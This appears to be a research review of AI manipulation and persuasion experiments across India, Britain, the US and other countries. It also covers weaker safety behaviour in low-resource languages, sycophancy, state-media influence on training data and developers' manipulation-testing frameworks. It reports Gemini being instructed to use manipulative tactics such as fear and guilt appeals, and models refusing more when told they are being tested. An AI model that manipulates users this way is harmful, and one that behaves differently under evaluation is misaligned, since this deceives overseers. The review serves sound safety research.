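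- Explicit steering: Gemini had the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy task, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum between a cautious fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on that division and whether to consult an adviser. In the health task, they chose between two food supplements and could consult an adviser or spend part of their bonus on a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

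Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in belief in two ways. A belief "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the favoured option moved at least halfway to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. It "flipped" if someone who had leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. They describe these measures and the two kinds of commitment as persuasive efficacy, because honest arguments can produce the same changes as manipulation. They separately measured propensity, which is how often the model used manipulative tactics.

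### What the AI changed

The paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who experienced it divided by the number who did not. In the policy task, 371 people in the explicit steering group strengthened their belief and 289 did not, so the odds were 1.28. Among card readers, the numbers were 312 and 354, so the odds were 0.88. Dividing 1.28 by 0.88 gives an odds ratio of 1.46. The share of people who strengthened their belief was 56% in the steering group and 47% among card readers, so the odds ratio does not mean that 46% more people did so.

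The table gives the odds ratio for explicit steering, then for non-explicit steering. A value of 1 means the AI did no better than the cards.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed petition or sought advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
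| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The AI had the largest effect on beliefs about investments. With explicit steering, 49% of eligible participants strengthened their preference for a fund, compared with 17% of people who read the cards. On health, the AI with non-explicit steering strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the model repetitive on health.

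The cards also argued for one side, so these figures measure only how much more the AI influenced people than a short written argument did. A comparison group that saw no arguments would have shown the AI's full influence.

In the policy task, Gemini used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to do so, and in 8.8% without those instructions. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups were the most common. A second AI model counted the tactics. It was about 95% accurate on clear, expert-labelled examples but matched human labels on only 57% of difficult ones, so the exact rates are uncertain.

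More manipulation did not reliably make the AI more successful. The two AI groups differed significantly on only three of the 12 outcomes, one in finance and two in health. In the policy task, more than nine in ten replies under non-explicit steering contained none of the eight tactics, so most of the persuasion there probably came from ordinary arguments.

People were also less likely to be persuaded in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it attacked other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and Gemini may have used fear or guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

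### What the comparison between countries measured

The researchers compared the three countries in pairs on each of the 12 outcomes. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were more likely to commit money and to sign a petition or seek advice, but their beliefs strengthened less.

Britain and the United States were more alike, with no significant difference between them in more than half of the comparisons. The paper's text reports this result for 9 of 14 comparisons, but four outcomes in three subjects allow only 12. The appendix shows no significant difference in seven of those 12.

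All these comparisons combine the two AI groups with the card readers, so a country can have a high overall rate because its people sign petitions readily, even if the AI has little effect on them. In the invented example below, a third of participants in each country read cards and the rest talk to an AI.

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Card readers who sign | 50% | 30% |
| AI participants who sign | 55% | 40% |
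| All participants who sign | 53% | 37% |
| Effect of the AI | 5 points | 10 points |

The AI's effect was twice as large in Y as in X, but a comparison of all participants would make people in X look easier to influence.

The health results suggest that something similar happened in the real experiment. Across the three countries, 10.5% of people who talked to the AI gave up part of their bonus for a supplement, compared with 9.7% of card readers, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet India's higher rate on this measure was one of the clearest national differences in the study. The AI could have caused that gap only by making Indians much more willing to pay and people in the other two countries less willing. More likely, Indian card readers were also more willing to pay.

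India stood out least in how often beliefs flipped, which is the measure closest to an AI winning over someone who disagreed with it. Indian and British participants did not differ significantly on this measure in either policy or finance.

To find out whether the AI had a larger effect in India, researchers would need to compare participants who used the AI with those who read cards within each country, then compare those differences across countries. The paper reports outcomes by condition and by country, but not by condition within each country. Akbulut and colleagues say they aim to release their data, which would make this calculation possible.

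Even then, the sample may be too small for some outcomes. Talking to the AI raised petition signing by about six percentage points overall. With 1,024 Indian and 1,217 British participants in the policy task, the AI's effects in the two countries would have to differ by about 12 points to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting it. The data on investment beliefs would be more useful, because the AI's effect on those beliefs was much larger.

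### Different questions and different money

Indian participants also did a somewhat different experiment. Akbulut and colleagues adapted the materials to each country, which made the tasks more realistic but the countries harder to compare.

| | India | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Farm subsidies, a national minimum wage, employee status for gig workers | Tax on private schools, high-speed rail, live facial recognition | Public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition |
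| Cautious fund, good and bad year | +12%, −5% | +8%, −2% | +8%, −2% |
| Risky fund, good and bad year | +30%, −30% | +25%, −25% | +25%, −25% |
| Bonus in the policy task | ₹180 | £3 | $3 |

Britain and the United States shared one policy, but India shared none with either. In any country, a petition about delivery workers' pay might attract more signatures than one about taxing private schools, so differences between countries could reflect the policies used. Health came closest to a fair comparison, since the appendix lists a single set of supplements.

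The bonuses also differed. At market exchange rates, ₹180 is worth only about $2, but $2 buys more in India than in the United States, so it is unclear who gave up more by donating. In the finance task, the Indian bonus is ₹180 in the main text but ₹60 in the instructions shown to participants. Those instructions also said that Indian participants could lose "part or all" of the bonus, whereas the British and American versions said half. The payout table showed a loss of half in all three countries.

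All the Indian materials printed in the paper are in English. People who do paid online tasks in English are likely to be more educated and more used to technology than most Indians. The results are therefore weak evidence about people like a farmer who speaks only Tamil, and many claims about uneven exposure are mainly about such people.

Crowd workers may also sign a petition because they think the person paying them wants them to. If the Indian participants depended more on this income, they might have agreed to more requests without believing more in the cause. This would fit the pattern of weaker beliefs and more commitments, though the researchers did not test it.

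The pattern doesn't need an explanation specific to India. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether AI conversations could persuade people to sign real British petitions. It found sizeable effects on behaviour, but these were not correlated with the effects on attitudes. In Britain as well as in India, a conversation may therefore get someone's signature without changing their opinion much.

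### Persuasion experiments in other countries

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found large differences between countries, but equally large differences within one country. They asked people to discuss an election with an AI that supported one candidate. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election, and the team later ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland.

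*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that an AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*.

The AI moved Canadians' opinions more than twice as much as Americans', but probably not because Canadians are more gullible. Americans were hard to move on Donald Trump, about whom most had heard arguments for years. On legalising psychedelic drugs, a question they had thought about less, the AI moved people in Massachusetts by roughly 10 to 14 points, about as much as it moved Canadians.

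These experiments measured opinions, not how people voted, and did so under favourable conditions: participants volunteered and knew that the AI would try to persuade them. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News) reports that the chatbots seldom changed which candidate people planned to support.

British evidence also suggests that the AI system matters a great deal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, moved opinions by 11.8 and 8.6 points. That 3.2-point difference within one country is more than half as large as the gap between Lin and colleagues' Canadian and American results.

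Hackenburg and colleagues also tested several persuasion methods. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so some of the persuasion may count as manipulation.

Tailoring arguments to each person's views and background added less than half a point. This suggests that the same arguments work on many kinds of people, which is weak evidence against large differences between groups. However, one group could still respond more strongly than another to every argument.

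Effects in everyday use may be much smaller than in these experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which an AI assistant covertly tried to change 3,160 people's views on universal basic income. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 of a standard deviation, about a tenth of the 0.36 that the researchers got from one open conversation in a survey. The researchers suggest that participants seldom had a conversation in which the AI could argue for its position. National differences in how people use AI could therefore matter more than differences in how they respond to an argument.

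Outside the West, researchers have mostly studied narrower questions. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports a trial with 2,671 parents in Shanghai and Anhui Province in China. Over two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of those who received usual care. This shows that a chatbot can influence an important decision in China, but through helpful persuasion rather than manipulation, and the trial had no comparison group in another country. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested whether 480 people in Japan were more likely to change their minds after watching one AI change its mind.

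There appears to be no large published experiment on AI persuasion in Africa or Latin America, and DeepMind's appears to be the only one in South Asia. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combines seven studies and describes the evidence as overwhelmingly Western and centred on the United States. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) leaves differences by education and culture to future research. There is therefore no direct experimental evidence on whether Nigerians or Peruvians, for example, are especially easy for an AI to manipulate.

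### Trust, literacy and prior information

Trust in AI might make people in some countries easier to influence, since people who expect good advice from a chatbot may question it less. Indians were among the least worried about AI in the Pew survey that the World Bank cites, but someone can be unworried about AI without believing what it writes.

The experimental evidence on trust is mixed. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), researchers told Americans that the AI they were talking to came from one country or another. Participants moved towards the AI's position whichever country they were told it came from. In three of the four conditions, their trust in AI did not predict their opinions afterwards. People who trusted the AI as a useful tool moved more, but people who saw it as sincere and principled moved less. The researchers hypothesise that this second group thought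 of it as loyal to a foreign country.

People's beliefs about a particular system may matter more than their attitude to AI in general. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less effective at correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. People in a country where most trust AI could therefore still resist a chatbot associated with a rival party or government.

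Knowing how AI works may also protect people. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a short training exercise cut by 42% the odds that an AI would persuade participants. All 274 participants were in the United States, so the study doesn't show that lower AI literacy explains differences between countries.

The third proposed cause, having less prior information, has better support. It fits the contrast between Trump and psychedelics and Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that new facts persuade. But how much people know depends on the subject. An Indian farmer may know far more about fertiliser subsidies than a British office worker knows about high-speed rail. If weak local media leave voters with little reliable information about a candidate, an AI could influence them more, but because they lack information rather than because of their nationality.

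DeepMind's data could help test two of these causes. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their attitudes to AI and their skill in using it, but did not report the answers by country. If Indians who trusted AI more also responded more strongly to it than to the cards, trust would be a more convincing explanation. The study has no similar measure of how much people already knew about the policies.

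### Why "gullible" is the wrong word

Even if people in one country were easier to persuade on average, that would not mean the whole population was gullible. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers dispute whether particular groups respond differently to the same message. Where groups do differ, they usually overlap a great deal. Suppose an AI persuades 12% of people in one country and 9% in another. The first country's rate is a third higher, but the AI still fails to persuade 88% of people there.

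The word also implies that the targets are at fault. An AI may persuade more people because it invents facts, because the subject is unfamiliar or because nobody has published a correction. Developers can address the invented facts, and journalists can explain the subject and publish corrections.

Governments can also misuse the idea that people in some countries are easier to manipulate, because it gives officials a reason to decide what citizens may read. In Ethiopia, where the government already uses the language of fact-checking in its propaganda, a claim that the public is unusually easy to fool would strengthen the government's case for censorship.

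Overlooking real differences would also be a mistake. If a model proved twice as persuasive in Hausa-speaking communities as in Britain, those communities would need to know, and so would the company selling it. An experiment could establish such a difference by using the same task and an equally valuable reward in both places, with native speakers checking the translations. It would need a control group in each place that never talks to the AI, and it would have to report the AI's effect separately for each.

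## Do AI models behave less safely in languages other than English?

Many AI models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with little training text than they do in English. The gap has almost disappeared in some newer open models but remains wide in others. Refusing harmful requests is only one part of safe behaviour. A model can also agree with a user's false belief or repeat a government's version of events, and both failures are closer to manipulation than a missed refusal is.

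### Why refusals may not carry over

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of harmful requests and suitable replies, and most of those examples are in English. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that other languages made up only 3% of the fine-tuning data for Llama 3, Meta's open model. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on weapons and hacking risks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes safety training as weakest in lower-resource languages.

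Safety research has the same imbalance. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) were in English only. Ten were in Chinese only, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each. The other 16 combined English with other languages. One of these covered 106 languages, but its test cases were automatic translations from English.

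That review doesn't cover companies' private data or anything published since 2024. A newer review, *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), classed 189 of 207 safety studies (91.3%) as entirely or mainly about English. It searched only for papers written in English, so it may have missed some work on other languages.

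A model might answer a harmful request in Yoruba because its internal processing doesn't distinguish the request from a harmless one, or because it does but this fails to trigger a refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested both explanations on three small open models from 2024, in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in six low-resource languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba.

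The researchers then examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads a text. For ten high-resource languages, they averaged the activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones to get a "harmfulness direction". A new request's harmfulness score is the dot product *h* · *v*, where *h* is the request's list of activations and *v* is the harmfulness direction scaled to length 1.

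In the low-resource languages, these scores still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, usually well. But the harmful requests scored lower than in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. When the researchers artificially raised the scores, the models refused many of the harmful requests they had previously failed to refuse.

Suppose a model scores requests for harmfulness and refuses any that score above 10. In English, harmful requests score about 14 and harmless ones about 4. In Yoruba, the scores are about 9 and 2. The model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in both languages, but it answers most harmful requests in Yoruba because the cut-off suits English. Real models have no single cut-off, and the separation between harmful and harmless requests was weaker in some languages, so this explains many of the failures but not all.

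### How large is the gap in 2026?

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review from August 2026, reports that safeguards fail more than seven times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026). The review covers 50 studies published since 2020, selected from about 1,500 records. The studies tested a range of models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The sevenfold figure appears in an appendix, without an explanation of how the researchers combined the studies. The largest gap in the main text was for GPT-4 in 2023, which failed 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones.

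Other estimates vary widely. One study in the review found that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4's rate of harmful answers rose from 1% in English to 35%. Mustafa and Wu cite a test in which safety scores fell only from 55.85% in Chinese to 46.15% in Swahili.

Ratios are a poor way to compare these results, because they depend heavily on how often the model fails in the high-resource language. If one model's rate of harmful answers rises from 1% in the high-resource language to 7% in the low-resource one, and another's rises from 10% to 70%, both increases are sevenfold, but the second model gives ten times as many harmful answers in the low-resource language.

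A more recent study, *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026), tested open models on 200 harmful requests in English and on versions of the same requests in 60 languages. An AI judge decided which answers were unsafe. The researchers also measured how often each model refused harmless requests with similar wording.

| Open model | Unsafe answers, English originals | Unsafe answers, translated versions | Harmless requests refused |
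|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Not every current model shows a sevenfold gap. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS gave almost no unsafe answers in any language group, and Llama did worse in English. But a model that is safe in English may not be safe in other languages. Olmo and GPT-OSS both had an unsafe answer rate of 0% in English, yet in Bengali the rate was 25.1% for Olmo and 0.3% for GPT-OSS.

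The translated versions also varied the details of each request, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of language. Because Neuwinger and colleagues tested only open models, their results don't show how far the gap has narrowed in closed ones such as Claude.

### Teaching models to refuse in more languages

The most direct remedy is to include more languages in safety training. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started with two versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused harmful requests. They used pairs of example replies to retrain both models to prefer refusals to harmful answers. The larger model still gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian when the examples were only in English, compared with 1.5% when they were in 12 European languages.

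The smaller model doesn't fit this pattern. Across all 12 languages, it gave unsafe answers to 2.5% of requests after English-only training and 3.5% after multilingual training. The multilingual training set was also 12 times as large as the English one, so the larger model's improvement may partly come from having more examples, whatever their language.

Training a model on locally written text can make it safer where translation would lose slang. Lim and colleagues used posts from Singaporean forums to train a model in Singlish, an English creole with Chinese, Malay and Tamil influences. Toxic replies to unsafe prompts fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, while refusals of safe prompts rose only from 0.2% to 1.0%. In their abstract, they describe this as a 99% reduction in toxicity, but these rates imply about 83%.

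Producing harmful examples in dozens of languages is difficult, partly because AI translators may refuse to translate them. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the harmful words in a request with labelled blanks, translating the rest and then filling the blanks in the new language. If the blank stands for a substance, the local name of an illegal drug can make the request harmful, while "ginger tea" makes it harmless. Training on both versions can teach a model to respond to what a request is about, not just how it is phrased.

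Safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels in a sample but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. GPT-OSS may therefore have been right to refuse some of the requests labeled harmless. Excessive refusal would still be a problem if it prevented, for example, a Hausa-speaking journalist from getting help to explain an armed group's slogans.

Without retraining the model, Aziz and colleagues adjusted the point at which it refuses, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. In the six languages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. A small team could collect 64 examples for a language that lacks a large dataset. However, the method works on a model's activations, so only someone who runs the model can apply it.

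### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or propose something dangerous. It need not be deliberate, so it isn't always manipulation. But if a chatbot confirms a false rumour that a user repeats, the user may believe it for longer, which prolongs the effects of manipulation that began elsewhere.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, June 2026) tested six open models in 38 languages, with 150 prompts per language on each of 33 topics, from entertainment to immigration and illegal activities. For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. They then calculated which reply the model assigned a higher probability, rather than having it write its own.

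Multiplying the probabilities of every token (a word or piece of a word) would penalise longer replies. The researchers therefore gave a reply of *N* tokens this score:

score = (1/*N*) × the sum of log P(token, given the prompt and the tokens before it)

The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply scored higher.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 least-covered languages |
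|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, a model adapted for Indian languages, showed almost no gap in the low-resource group, which included Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, so developers can prevent the problem in languages they choose to support. But in the least-covered group, which included Khmer, Lao and Burmese, Sarvam-M had the largest rise of any model, 36.4 points.

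These figures may exaggerate how much models flatter their users. A model that understood too little Khmer to prefer either reply would choose the agreeing one about half the time. The rates in the last column range from 35% to 57%, so a loss of any preference could explain much of the rise. That explanation fits less well for dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, where several models favoured agreement more than 70% of the time.

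The gap between languages was no smaller on sensitive topics. Qwen's rate was 19.8 points higher in the least-covered languages than in the high-resource ones on topics such as crime and drugs, and 18.2 points higher on neutral topics. Shah and colleagues partly attribute the gap to how models split words into tokens, since rates tended to be higher in languages whose words break into many tokens. But those languages usually have less training text too, so the correlation doesn't prove that splitting is the cause.

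The models had at most 24 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have. The researchers defend this choice by noting that small open models can run on cheap hardware where internet connections are poor. The test also can't show whether a model that disagrees at first would give in if the user kept insisting.

### Better behaviour under test

Safety scores are useful only if models behave the same way with ordinary users as they do in tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (October 2026), Garg, Mitra and colleagues checked this with four open models in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and English. They sent each model 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in every language. Each request came either with no notice or with one of four notices about monitoring or testing, written in the language of the request.

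| Notice before the request | Change in refusals, harmful requests | Change in refusals, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs replies to improve its service | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| A safety team reviews the logged replies | +7.1 points | +1.8 points |
| This is a safety test (as a technical tag) | +9.0 points | +3.0 points |
| This is a safety test (in plain words) | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |

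The plain-words notice raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English. In the Indian languages, it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.9% to 11.3%.

The possible error in a safety score is large. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests from ordinary Hindi speakers, but a test overstates that rate by 14.4 percentage points. The score would be 94.4%, implying that 5.6% of harmful requests get through when the true figure is 20%.

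The notice also brought refusals in the Indian languages level with those in English. A test that a model recognises could therefore show no language gap even where ordinary users face one. But Garg and colleagues told the models explicitly that they were being tested, which most safety tests don't do. A model that has to infer this from the requests may change its behaviour less. The researchers also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that two of the models offer, so the effect could differ in normal use.

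### How state media shapes a chatbot's answers

A country's news media can affect the answers people get from a chatbot, even if they never read a newspaper. Language models learn from web text, and governments that control the media also influence much of that text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this process in China through a series of studies in *State media control influences large language models*.

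The researchers first compared known state-scripted or state-selected articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long passages with the state material, 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Commercial models could also complete 3% to 10% of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, which suggests those phrases were in the models' training data.

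To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers further trained an open Llama 2 model on state-scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after 64,000 articles it answered that China was a democracy. Other Chinese text also made answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The experiment shows that state-scripted news can change a model's answers, but not how strong the effect is in commercial models, because recently added text can have an unusually large influence.

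Waight and colleagues then asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which came from which language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%.

The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of one language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured those in power, compared with their answers in English. Those models have since been retired, but the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the study with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries (*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Good Authority). They have no evidence that governments set out to influence the models.

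This means weak or captive news media can affect people's private conversations with AI, because models learn partly from journalists' work. The 37 countries include India, Pakistan, Nepal and Brazil, but South Africa is the only African country among them. The 70% rule excludes languages that several countries share, such as Bengali. The pattern across countries is also a correlation, and the Chinese experiments can't establish what causes it in other countries, such as Pakistan.

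These audits measured political slant, not how often chatbots repeat false claims. A favourable answer can be accurate, and the English answer used for comparison may itself be slanted. To audit false claims, researchers would need to put a list of specific falsehoods to each chatbot in every language and have native speakers check the replies.

Developers can filter state propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one model's developers did this for Russian-language text, selecting by topic as well as by source. In the Chinese case, blocking official websites would have missed most of the matching documents, because only 12% came from known government or news sites. Filtering also requires someone to decide what counts as propaganda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state-media articles, could help researchers look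 for similar text from countries other than China.

### Would fewer refusals lead to more manipulation?

Nobody has measured whether manipulation increases in languages where models refuse less. Fewer refusals probably help propagandists only a little, because much of what they need doesn't look harmful. The Rwandan network, for example, asked for ideas for thanking the ruling party, as a party volunteer might. Claude also wrote fake news for the operator in Gaibandha. Refusal tests based on lists of crimes would miss many such requests.

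If a model refuses a propagandist's request, they can switch to another. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that two public open models without working refusals gave unsafe answers to 59% and 68% of harmful requests across 12 European languages.

The share of would-be propagandists who succeed because a model's safeguards are weaker in their language is roughly the share who use the model, times the drop in its refusal rate, times the share who would give up after a refusal. Suppose half of them use the model, and its refusal rate is 44 percentage points lower in their language, as in the experiment by Aziz and colleagues. If one in ten would give up after a refusal, about 2% of all would-be propagandists get what they want because of the weaker safeguards (0.5 × 0.44 × 0.1). If half would give up, the figure is 11%.

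The share of propagandists who would give up after a model refuses them is probably higher in Hausa than in Bengali. If only a few leading models write convincing Hausa, a propagandist they refuse has to accept worse text or hire a writer. One company's refusals matter less in a language that many open models write well. Stronger safeguards could therefore do the most good in a language just after the first few models become fluent in it, before open models do too.

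The argument that open models are available anyway applies only to people who want to misuse AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour isn't looking for a model with weak safeguards, and may have no other source in their language to check the answer against. Better refusals may not help them either. GPT-OSS-20B gave almost no unsafe answers when Neuwinger and colleagues tested it with harmful requests, but a study cited by Lemofouet and colleagues found that it gave false advice in Hausa that presented toxic local products as safe for people.

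## Do developers and governments test for manipulation outside the English-speaking world?

Developers and governments do very little testing for manipulation outside the English-speaking world. Google DeepMind has tested manipulation on people in India, but with materials in English. OpenAI's current framework doesn't require a manipulation test before release. Governments have jointly tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, but they checked how well safeguards held up against harmful requests, which doesn't show whether a model can manipulate people.

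### Google DeepMind's threshold

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for and how they will respond if a model proves dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers manipulation as well as weapons, hacking and AI research. For each danger it sets a "critical capability level", the point at which a model without safeguards could do severe harm. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. The company calls this level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

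A test result can affect a release in three ways:

1. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, the company tests how close the model is to the level. It repeats the full assessment for later versions only if they are substantially more capable.
2. A model that reaches a lower "alert threshold" gets a closer look. If the company judges that the model is still far from the level, it may simply adjust the threshold.
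3. A model that reaches the level itself needs safeguards and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must agree before release.

At the last stage, the company may take into account that rival models are just as capable and less well protected, so a highly manipulative model could still go on sale.

The threshold doesn't specify a language or country, so a "high stakes context" could be an election in Bangladesh, but the company chooses the contexts. For Gemini 3 Pro, it focused on the areas where its own experts thought severe harm was most likely.

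Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the manipulation test with human participants for that model's release. All 610 participants were in Britain. Of these, 421 talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and given manipulative tactics it could use, while 189 read cards instead. The model changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures. It was not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results were not close to the alert threshold. The report's text doesn't give a number for that threshold, so outsiders can't judge how far below it the results were.

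A test with groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points on an outcome that half of the participants show. That is enough to identify a very manipulative model, which is the purpose of the threshold, but the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

Two further tests examined Gemini 3 Pro's replies without human participants. In simulated conversations with another chatbot playing the user, the model used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor. Outside testers also sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies.

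The Indian and American results appeared in March 2026, four months after the safety report. Akbulut and colleagues concluded from them that findings from one region may not hold in others. If that is right, a British sample could not show that the model was below the alert threshold in India or Nigeria. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 14 pages to manipulation, including independent testing, up from about three for Gemini 3 Pro. Its separate chapter on safeguards against misuse covers hacking and weapons, but not manipulation.

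### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a core danger. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company stopped testing specifically for persuasion when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk. Under the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI addresses persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

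Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion on the list of dangers it was still researching. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best parts of the original framework, because other companies' similar frameworks left it out.

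OpenAI's documents cover manipulation again because of new laws in California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with those laws, lists harmful manipulation as one of four "systemic" risks and mentions election interference and influence operations. It describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, so it specifies no manipulation result that would delay a release.

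Anthropic and Meta were among the companies whose frameworks did not include persuasion in early 2025. Anthropic's thresholds covered weapons and automated AI research, and Meta's covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Akbulut and colleagues note that both companies had mentioned manipulation or related ideas in other documents. Anthropic also investigates misuse after release, which is how it found the fake newsroom in Gaibandha. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) goes further by assessing harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous capabilities, alongside weapons and hacking.

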